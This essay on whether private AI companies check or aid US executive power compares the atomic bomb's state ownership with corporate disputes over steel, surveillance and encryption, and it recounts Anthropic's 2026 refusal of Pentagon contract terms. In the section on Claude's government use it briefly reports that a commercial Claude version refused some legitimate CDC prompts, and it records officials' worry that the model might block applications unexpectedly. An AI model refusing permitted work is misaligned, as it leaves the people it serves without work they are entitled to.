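# Frontier AI companies as partners of, or checks on, executive power

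## How the US government owned the bomb, and how AI differs

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and the government owns none of them. The executive, meaning the president and the departments and agencies that answer to him, buys their models and regulates the companies. Congress, the courts and the states are separate from the executive and can limit what a president does.

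Whether private ownership of AI limits the president's power or adds to it became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic refused contract terms the Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) wanted for Anthropic's models. The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent for anyone who argues that such a powerful technology cannot stay under private control. The US government paid for the bomb, owned it and forbade anyone else to make one.

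### What the state owned

The Army built the first bombs during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project. The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), then transferred the program to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it a monopoly. The Commission became the sole owner of every plant that produced fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, except for research equipment too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also took ownership of all existing and future fissionable material in the country and compensated private owners. It could distribute material for research or medicine, but never enough for a weapon. The Act also made it illegal to make or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorization.

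The government also controlled knowledge about the bomb. "Restricted data" covered all information about making or using atomic weapons and producing fissionable material, unless the Commission cleared it for publication. The rule applied to anyone who had such data, however they got it, and passing it on with intent to injure the United States could be punished by death. Congress also barred patents on inventions useful solely for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, and revoked existing ones with compensation, so companies could not acquire private rights to the bomb. Anyone who invented something useful for either purpose had to report it, normally within sixty days.

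The president had only partial control over the Commission. He appointed its five members with the Senate's consent, and the statute let him remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He had much more direct control over the weapons themselves. The Commission could produce bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. He set the yearly quantity of fissionable material, could order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and made the final decision when the military departments objected to something the Commission did. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a commentary on the statute, points out that Congress wrote nothing about firing the weapons. From the Eisenhower years the military held most of the stockpile but could not use it without presidential authority, direct or delegated. State ownership therefore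 left the president subject to public limits, such as Senate confirmation and the terms of the statute, but to no private ones.

Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954, but only for reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of that year (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 703*, 1954) let companies own nuclear plants if the Commission licensed them. Its definition of a "utilization facility", the kind of equipment a company might run, expressly excluded atomic weapons. The United States kept title to the nuclear material, and weapons production still needed the president's consent each year. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change less to a need for electricity than to Cold War prestige, as officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power. By August 1955 five power companies had announced plans for plants,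 but the private nuclear industry that developed never gained control of the weapons programme.

### Companies that ran the plants

The government owned the plants and laboratories, but the Army hired companies and universities to run them, and the Commission continued this practice. The 1946 statute allowed this on condition that contractors at the production plants file reports, accept frequent inspection and get permission before subcontracting any work.

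The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, after the government persuaded it to. According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943), which set out the background to the company's contract with the government, DuPont lent chemical engineers to the project in August 1942 but did not learn what the work was for until November. After a three-day review, it reported grave difficulties but no apparently fatal ones, and suggested that the government first compare plutonium with two rival processes. A committee of five, three of them on loan from DuPont, did so in six days. The government then asked DuPont again and insisted when the company said it was reluctant. DuPont signed on 21 December. The company had good reason to want its warnings on paper, since the reactors might well have failed, but nothing in the record suggests that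 it objected to the weapon.

DuPont worried mainly about its reputation. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the company, still smarting from charges of profiteering in the First World War, took the job for its costs plus one dollar, offered all patents to the government and vowed to leave the bomb business afterwards. It left Hanford in 1946 as planned, not in protest. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, an official history of the postwar years, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, turned to General Electric to replace it. General Electric agreed, and in the same deal got a government-owned laboratory near its home plant in which to pursue atomic power. It began running Hanford in September 1946, and Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951) reported that its contract had been extended to June 1956. DuPont later returned to the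 bomb business, and Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that it signed up to build the plant for the hydrogen bomb, again for a dollar and with all patents going to the government.

The University of California, which ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and its offshoot at Sandia, in New Mexico, came closer to refusing on principle. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), a history that Sandia itself published, records that the university asked to give up Sandia because its regents held that an academic institution should have no part in ordnance work in peacetime. The Commission found a replacement in AT&T, the telephone company, after asking President Truman to help. Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, on 13 May that the company could render "an exceptional service in the national interest".

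Wilson did bargain. The Justice Department had sued AT&T that January under antitrust law to break up the combination of factory and laboratory that made the company suitable for Sandia, and he wanted an assurance that the government would not use the contract against AT&T in court. He also insisted on taking no fee and no profit, for fear of the "merchants of death" label, and the company's lawyers won an indemnity that covered even its own negligence. After one conversation, Wilson noted that the Commission's chairman had hinted that the Justice Department had no plans to press the suit. It is hard to say whether AT&T got anything for its help. The department refused a formal postponement, but the case did not move forward until 1951, and the 1956 settlement let AT&T keep its manufacturing arm. Furman's in-house history, as one would expect, gives more weight to the company's tradition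 of public service, but it also includes the evidence for the less flattering reading.

In Furman's account of the negotiations, AT&T made demands only about its own affairs, and none about when, where or against whom the armed forces might use what Sandia made. It is hard to see what leverage could have backed such a demand. Sandia Corporation, the company set up to run the laboratory, owned a thousand dollars in savings bonds. The government owned the buildings and furniture, the Commission decided who held the patents, and the corporation paid its bills from a government bank account. A lawyer on the company's side described such a contractor as in effect "an agency or instrumentality of the Government". A contractor could leave, but it owned no weapons and had no other customer for them.

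A contractor did have skilled people, and their departure could hurt the government's weapons capability. Many scientists left Los Alamos for civilian life after the war. By early 1946, according to the Department of Energy, the Army had concluded that the laboratory could not, at least for the time being, keep the more complex plutonium bomb ready for use. The Army fell back on the simpler Hiroshima design, which wasted uranium. Although the scientists weren't trying to restrain the executive, their departure reduced its capability more than DuPont's exit did.

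### Scientists who tried to limit the bomb's use

In the summer of 1945, while the Army still ran the project, some of the scientists tried to restrain the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) was written by a committee of seven at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which did much of the project's plutonium research. It argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium would stop other nations from building a bomb for more than a few years, so American safety depended on an international agreement. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. The report proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It also argued that even if an agreement was hopeless, early use would start an arms race that the United States should delay while it extended its lead.

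James Franck, the chairman, took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town. Franck left the report with an assistant, and nobody knows whether Stimson ever read it. The committee advising Stimson on the bomb had already recommended using it without warning. On 16 June, the committee's panel of four scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, answered that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

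Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the project and had sat on Franck's committee, tried again a month later. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which he and 69 colleagues signed, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition opens by acknowledging that the decision was Truman's to make as Commander-in-Chief. Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, which he controlled. According to *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016), Szilard gave it to the physicist Arthur Compton, who sent it to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves, who kept it until August. By then Stimson was in Europe with Truman, Stimson's assistant filed the petition as secret, and neither man saw it before Hiroshima. At Oak Ridge,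 the uranium site in Tennessee, the military stopped people from collecting signatures. Secrecy also limited opposition, because most workers on the project did not know that they were building a bomb.

Many signers of Szilard's petition suffered for it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few continued in weapons work, some because they could not get clearance and others because they no longer wanted to. Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text, found government lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates their jobs ended. Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

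Franck and Szilard could rely only on persuasion, and the Army, whose plans they were questioning, decided who would hear them. They might have failed even with a better hearing. The scientists with the best access to Stimson disagreed with Franck on the merits, and Szilard's petition might have changed nothing even if it had reached Truman.

### How AI differs

A frontier AI company starts from a much stronger position. Patell and Guest (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Restraint* that in the United States, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. The government is their customer, for example through Pentagon awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

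Investors and paying customers finance most of the training of AI models, so the government does not own the results, whereas it was the only lawful owner of the plutonium from Hanford. Businesses and individuals use the same models as the government, or closely related ones, and a company that loses a federal contract still has income. AI also reaches its users differently, because the developer usually keeps a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, on its own servers or a cloud provider's and sells access. While the company runs the system, it can monitor, filter or cut off a customer's use. How much of that control it keeps when the model runs on a classified government network depends on the contract and the engineering.

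Early atomic bombs, like AI models, needed regular upkeep. They used polonium to set off the chain reaction, and polonium loses half its strength in 138 days. When Hanford's reactors began to show wear in 1946, according to the Department of Energy, a halt in production could have made existing weapons useless within months. The Army owned the reactors, so it was able to put one on standby and run the other two at reduced power to make them last. An agency that depends on an AI model cannot protect its own supply this way, because newer models overtake older ones within months and only the developer has the data, code and staff to train the successor.

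The contrast is easy to overstate. Several companies sell comparable models, so if one refuses, the executive can hire a competitor, as Groves did when DuPont refused. Patell and Guest add that defense contractors, not the government, already do the main work of building many American military systems, and that the state and the AI companies may grow closer.

The state can also change the law, though copying the 1946 regime would not be simple. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a usable precedent for classifying AI research. They think agencies would need new authority from Congress, and courts would regard such classification as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. American courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

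### Checks, partners and four questions

Here, a check is anything that makes an executive action slower, harder, more public, narrower or impossible. A partner is a company that gives the executive capability, money, political support or freedom from other checks. Both words describe a company's effect, whatever its motives, and the same company can be both. AT&T ran a weapons laboratory for Truman while it fought his Justice Department in court. An AI company that sells the Pentagon a model for most purposes but refuses it for two is also both. The refusal has force largely because the company is already a supplier, since the government can ignore the limits set by a firm it never intended to buy from.

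A company's refusal differs from a constitutional check. When the Senate rejects a nominee or a court strikes down an order, it acts on a legal mandate, and the president cannot seek approval from another Senate or an equivalent body. A company acts on its property and contract rights. Its refusal binds no one outside the deal, its directors do not answer to voters, and it can give in if offered enough money or put under enough pressure. The two can work together. If a refusal leads to a court case, a judge may rule on what the executive did to the company, and that ruling, rather than the refusal, would bind the executive.

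Companies and officials both have reasons to describe a dispute in their own favour, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every case and to look for answers in contracts, orders and court records before press statements.

1. What did the executive want? The demand in a draft contract may be narrower or wider than the one an official makes in public.
2. What could the company withhold? It might be the model itself, future versions, skilled staff, money or public support. It matters a great deal whether a competitor could supply the same thing.
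3. What did the executive do next? It may bargain, buy elsewhere, punish the company, compel it or drop the matter.
4. What did the executive obtain in the end? After DuPont left Hanford the government still had its plutonium plant, with General Electric running it. If the executive gets the same capability from the next supplier, the first company's refusal has cost it some time and trouble, and perhaps some publicity, but has not stopped it.

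## Companies that resisted or helped presidents before frontier AI

The contractors that ran the bomb plants owned almost nothing the government needed, but in five later disputes the companies controlled something it did need: steel mills, telephone lines, stored email, the software on a phone, or the skill to make computers analyze drone video. Only the steel companies stopped a president outright, and they did it by suing, not by withholding steel.

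### Truman and the steel mills

In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman wanted steel production to continue without a break. The steel companies and their workers' union had failed for months to agree on a new contract, and the union called a strike for 9 April. A few hours before the strike, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills and run them. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress took no action.

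The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, an appeals court suspended his order the same day, and the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case within two weeks. The Court decided *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on 2 June 1952 by a vote of 6–3, according to Annenberg Classroom. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes did allow seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and complained that one procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress had also rejected a 1947 proposal to allow seizures in labor emergencies.

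Lawyers now mostly remember the case for a concurring opinion. Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
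3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its lowest, because he can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set other procedures for seizing property and Truman had used none of them. He also rejected the argument that sending troops abroad gives a president the power to seize the companies that supply them at home.

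Truman returned the mills after holding them for a little less than eight weeks, and the steelworkers then went on strike for about seven. The ruling bound him completely, but it protected the companies only from a president acting without Congress. Black wrote that Congress could authorize such a taking, and one of the statutes Jackson listed already let the government seize a plant that failed to fill its obligatory orders. The steel companies had not refused any such order, and a company that did would have had a weaker case.

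### The telephone companies after September 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect certain calls, emails and records inside the United States without warrants. The agency needed the telephone companies' help because they owned the cables and switches. A draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden later leaked, identifies the companies only by letter. Companies A, B and C gave access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the country. Julian Sanchez reports in Ars Technica that experts think A and B are almost certainly AT&T and Verizon. Both had contacted the NSA and asked "what can we do to help?" before Bush signed the authorization.

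According to the draft report, NSA staff told the companies that taking part was voluntary. All three agreed within days, though they could have asked for a lot in return, since General Keith Alexander, who became the agency's director in 2005, believed that losing Companies A and B would irrevocably damage American signals intelligence. In 2003 Company C, worried about its liability, asked the attorney general for a written opinion that the program was legal and for an order to comply, and it received a letter that covered both.

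Other companies held back, mostly because of legal concerns. Company F's chief executive agreed to help with email, but the company never did, because of concerns about liability. Company G wanted advice from outside lawyers, and the NSA stopped seeking its help rather than share the secret with more people. The Salt Lake Tribune's *NSA conducted blanket surveillance of Salt Lakers during 2002 Games* (2019) identifies Company E, the best-known refuser, as the Denver telephone company Qwest.

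Qwest's refusal to help the NSA is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. In CBS News' *Why Qwest Hung Up On NSA*, a lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, then Qwest's chief executive, says that Nacchio turned the NSA down when he learned that officials had no legal authority for the request and did not want to go to the special court for such requests. But according to the inspector general's draft, Qwest's chief executive agreed on 11 February 2002 to provide call records for security at the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, and the company's general counsel decided against it only after talks continued into 2003. emptywheel's *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA* compares these accounts with a 2013 Wall Street Journal report that Qwest had helped to monitor the content of all email and text messages around Salt Lake City during the Games, and concludes that they are inconsistent. Nacchio has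 since said, according to ExposeFacts' *Former NSA executive*, that he knew of no such cooperation but that officials could have gone to other executives without telling him. It seems fairly clear that Qwest never became a regular supplier of call records.

Whether the government punished Qwest is also uncertain. USA Today reported that the NSA warned the company that a refusal might hurt its chances of winning classified contracts. CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?* describes court papers in which Nacchio's lawyers argued that Qwest had in fact lost NSA work after he rejected a request in February 2001, months before the attacks. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, which gave him an obvious motive to make it. The judge would not let him argue retaliation at trial, and a jury convicted him on 19 counts. No court ever decided whether the NSA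 had retaliated.

The NSA got most of what it wanted without Qwest, but publicity led it to change its methods. After The New York Times revealed the warrantless surveillance in December 2005, one cooperating company told the agency it would prefer a court order for the call records. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court signed one in May 2006, and the NSA continued its bulk collection under essentially the same authority as before.

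Publicity also led customers to file dozens of lawsuits against the companies. In a case against AT&T, a judge refused to dismiss the suit on state-secrets grounds because the government had admitted that the program existed. Liu (2008), in *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008*, a report for Congress, describes the political debate that followed over whether to give the companies retroactive immunity. Supporters said that companies would stop helping intelligence agencies if they could be sued for it. Opponents said that immunity would deprive people of a remedy for illegal wiretapping, and Senator Russ Feingold called it a "get out of jail free" card. The Senate voted for immunity in February 2008, the House removed it in March, and both then accepted a compromise that Bush signed on 10 July.

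A law passed by U.S. Congress (2008) required courts to dismiss a suit against a company if the attorney general certified, with substantial evidence, that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorized the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful". The law does not specify who had to make that determination. Between 2001 and 2006, the NSA sent companies 147 letters that asked for help and gave assurances of this kind. When the attorney general did not approve one renewal in March 2004, the letters cited the president's own counsel instead. The law also barred states from investigating the companies or penalizing them for their help.

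A federal appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011 (Justia, *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al*, 2011), so the companies that helped Bush paid no damages. The court did let a suit against the government go ahead, as Rozenshtein (2011) noted in *Ninth Circuit Upholds Telecom Immunity for Warrantless Wiretapping*. Whatever its reason for caution, Qwest avoided only a risk that Congress later removed for everyone.

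### Yahoo in the secret court

Unlike Qwest, Yahoo faced a direct legal command. The Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 110-55, the Protect America Act of 2007* explains that the Act, passed in August 2007, let the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence authorize, without a court order, surveillance of people reasonably believed to be abroad. When the government ordered Yahoo to hand over customers' communications under the Act, Yahoo refused, arguing that the demand violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

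The government took Yahoo to the surveillance court, which in April 2008 ordered the company to comply. Yahoo appealed. The government then asked for fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began handing over data in May while the appeal was pending. It lost the appeal in August. A redacted version of the ruling came out in January 2009 without Yahoo's name, and most of the court papers, including the threat of fines, stayed secret until 2014.

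Yahoo delayed the executive by some months and made it defend the program before judges, which none of the telephone companies had done. But the government won the appeal, which gave it a ruling to cite to the next company that objected. Yahoo's customers didn't know about the fight, so they could not reward the company for it.

### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016, at the Justice Department's request, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the work iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. His employer, San Bernardino County, owned the phone and had agreed to the search. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. The order required Apple to write software that would switch off this protection, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The FBI needed Apple because an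 iPhone accepts system software only if Apple has signed it. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their authority.

Apple refused, challenged the order and published a letter to its customers. According to *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a Harvard Law Review chapter, Apple had complied with such orders at least seventy times before. By 2016 strong encryption had become central to its business and set it apart from companies that make money by analyzing their users' data, so a public fight advertised one of its products. That commercial interest doesn't make its legal argument wrong, and in a separate narcotics case in New York, a judge agreed with Apple that the Act gave the government no such power.

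The California court never decided the question. In late March, the day before a scheduled hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had offered another way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and dropped its demand, so Apple did not have to write the software. The Justice Department also avoided a ruling that might have hurt it in later cases.

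### Google and Project Maven

Google's dispute began among its own staff. Project Maven, a Pentagon program launched in 2017, used machine learning to identify objects in drone video, and Google had a contract to help. In the spring of 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

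The Pentagon did not sue Google or try to blacklist it. Google was still finishing its contract, which gave the Pentagon time to hire other companies, and the data-analysis firm Palantir took over much of the work. Maven became a standard military system that later used Anthropic's Claude, and Google returned to military work. The employees changed what Google did for a few years but could not shut down the program.

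### Rozenshtein's theory of surveillance intermediaries

The best-known general account of such disputes is Alan Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), an article in the Stanford Law Review. Rozenshtein was working at the Justice Department when he first posted it, according to Anderson (2017), in *Alan Z. Rozenshtein on Digital Communications and Data Storage Companies*. A surveillance intermediary is a company such as Apple, Google or Facebook that carries or stores people's communications, so that the government has to go through it to reach them. These companies have financial and ideological reasons to resist, and Rozenshtein describes three ways in which they do it:

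- They stop cooperating voluntarily, do the minimum that the law requires, and sue.
- They design products that make surveillance harder, as Apple did with encryption.
- They campaign to turn legislators and the public against surveillance.

On this account, a company sets the constitutional checks in motion rather than replacing them. A lawsuit puts a surveillance practice before a judge, and a public dispute brings it to Congress's attention. Departments that care about trade or foreign relations may also start to argue with the investigators. But when a company builds a product that nobody can search, it can stop the government from using powers that voters and courts have approved, and Rozenshtein thinks this weakens democratic control over surveillance.

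Apple's case fits the theory in "Surveillance Intermediaries" well, since the company used all three methods of resistance the paper describes: litigation, product design and public advocacy. Yahoo used only litigation, because secrecy ruled out public advocacy. The steel companies were not intermediaries, but their lawsuit worked in the way the paper describes.

The telephone companies fit the theory less well. They too stood between the government and its targets, but they opened their networks to it. A former AT&T engineer described a room that seemed to exist only for "copying the whole Internet". The telephone companies had different incentives from Apple in 2016. They lost no customers by cooperating while the program was secret, and they may have valued good relations with their regulators. After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, American technology companies lost foreign business and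 had to show that they could refuse government demands. The theory therefore seems to hold for a certain period, or a certain state of public opinion, more than for private ownership in general.

*Cooperation or Resistance?* makes a similar objection and adds that companies resist when it suits them. In 2006 Google fought a subpoena for millions of search queries, which Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had obeyed, while critics were attacking its plan to launch a censored search engine in China. In 2016 Microsoft won a case over emails stored in Ireland. The rule it asked for was easy for it to follow because it knew which country each customer's data was in, but would have been awkward for Google and Facebook, whose data moved around the world. Rozenshtein largely accepts the point, writing that "we shouldn't rely on surveillance intermediaries to cure any democratic deficits" because their views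 can be idiosyncratic and the market only loosely reflects what the public wants.

The theory does not cover Google's exit from Maven, because no customer's data was at stake and the pressure came from employees who wanted Google to stop selling a service. A supplier in that position has no demand to contest in court. It can only leave, and the effect of leaving depends heavily on who else sells the service.

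### When a refusal held

The executive could replace Google with other contractors, and it could do without Qwest because bigger networks were helping. Apple seemed irreplaceable until someone else broke into the phone. But a company that the government cannot replace risks being seized. Truman seized the steel mills because he had no other source for that much steel.

At that point the company needs a judge who will rule, and the rulings fit Jackson's categories fairly well. The steel companies won because Truman had gone against Congress. Yahoo lost after Congress had authorized the surveillance. Apple's case fell somewhere near Jackson's "zone of twilight," since the All Writs Act fills gaps where Congress has been silent. One judge sided with Apple, and another never got to decide.

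The telephone program was arguably the most open to legal challenge of all. Federal law named two statutes as the "exclusive means" for this kind of surveillance, and Bush had bypassed both, though his lawyers argued that the Constitution and the 2001 authorization to use force allowed it. Yet no telephone company challenged the program in court. The NSA had asked Qwest to cooperate but had not ordered it to, so Qwest had no order to challenge, and the companies that agreed had good reason to keep quiet. An executive can avoid the courts for years if enough companies cooperate without being ordered to.

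A victory in court can be temporary if it rests on a statute. Microsoft won its case over emails stored in Ireland, but less than two years later, in March 2018, Congress changed the law to cover data held abroad.

Public disclosure can end a company's cooperation with the executive without a court ruling, even if the company never meant to resist. Western Union gave American intelligence agencies copies of international telegrams during the Second World War and, with no legal basis, for thirty years after it. It stopped when a Senate committee exposed the arrangement in the 1970s, but resumed informal cooperation after September 2001. The executive can also forbid disclosure. In 2016 Microsoft sued over secrecy orders, often indefinite, that barred it from telling customers about government demands for their data. It dropped the suit after the Justice Department issued tighter rules for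 such orders in October 2017.

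## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms in 2026

Project Maven, the drone-video program that Google left in 2018, grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyzes intelligence for the American military. The platform came to rely on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In February 2026 Anthropic refused terms that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon didn't stop until about October, and in the meantime it used Claude in a war with Iran.

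Much of the story became public through a lawsuit. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, contains a chronology that the government largely did not dispute. The chronology is therefore better evidence than either side's press statements, but it did not come from a neutral investigation. Much of it rests on emails between the two sides and on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff that the government did not contradict.

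### Claude in the Pentagon before the dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, approved Claude at the highest security levels for unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August the GSA agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

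Military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon granted the security clearance while both limits were in force.

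In court, the government cited only one earlier problem with Claude's refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. According to Lin's order, nothing in the record suggested that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

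### What the Pentagon asked for

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for everyday AI use. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

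On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. His memorandum on AI strategy required an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. The requirement appears in a subsection titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, the Pentagon could accept Anthropic's limits only by making an exception to its own policy.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanging emails and draft contract language with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that the talks began to sour in January, when Michael wrote after weeks of silence to ask for a revised position and Amodei repeated his two limits. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered the company "one more chance to align on core principles".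 Amodei sent a detailed defense of the limits on 15 January. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong choice.

### The reasons on each side

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Agencies can already buy Americans' location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could easily combine those records into profiles of millions of people. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but the gap in surveillance law would remain until Congress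 or the courts closed it.

The company also gave a moral reason, telling the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In a January essay, Amodei called for a hard line against the abuse of AI within democracies.

The Pentagon objected partly on practical grounds. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said it was often unclear what would fall into the two categories. He argued that the department could not negotiate each use with a vendor or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking an application. Michael also told Amodei that the military did not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons. Officials also objected on principle, arguing that limits on the armed forces should come from the law rather than from a company.

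Both sides said they did not want the Pentagon to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, said on 26 February that the department had "no interest" in either and that mass surveillance of Americans would be illegal, according to ChatAI's *Anthropic Resists Pentagon Pressure Over AI Deployment Limits*. If he was right about the law, the Pentagon would have given up little except the principle by accepting a ban on such surveillance. But Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, explains that Amodei rejected "all lawful uses" because he thought American law did allow domestic surveillance. Both men may have been sincere, since Parnell could have meant illegal wiretapping while Amodei worried about what an agency could do with data it had obtained legally.

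After Trump's order of 27 February, while the two sides were still exchanging drafts, Michael made two more serious accusations. In a memorandum of 2 March he wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained under oath that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits, and she described the proposal as an offer to relax them. Even so, a commander who has to call a company before using a tool would reasonably describe that as asking for permission. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* points to the kind of emergency in which nobody would have time to call.

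Michael also accused Anthropic of questioning the use of Claude during a military operation. He said that an unnamed executive had made the comment to a Pentagon software supplier. Lin's order does not name the operation, but it was probably the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Attack of the Fanboy, relaying another outlet's report, says that the military used Claude to help with the capture.

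It is unclear what the executive asked. The question may have been whether the operation was moral or legal, or only whether Claude could do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that case, and the government does not dispute this. One secondhand remark is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to supervise operations, though it understandably alarmed officials who were already arguing with the company about who decides how its tools are used.

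### Hegseth's ultimatum

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The court's account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not contest it. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. According to Heck, he did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

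He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product could endanger national security systems, and it lets an agency exclude the supplier. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

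Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Both could be true, since a product can be essential even if its maker is unreliable. But a government that truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to want to force a company it suspected to keep supplying it.

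### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 included a seizure power, which Truman bypassed in the steel case and Congress let expire in 1953. Under the main power that remains, the president can require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before its other orders. A company that willfully refuses commits a crime.

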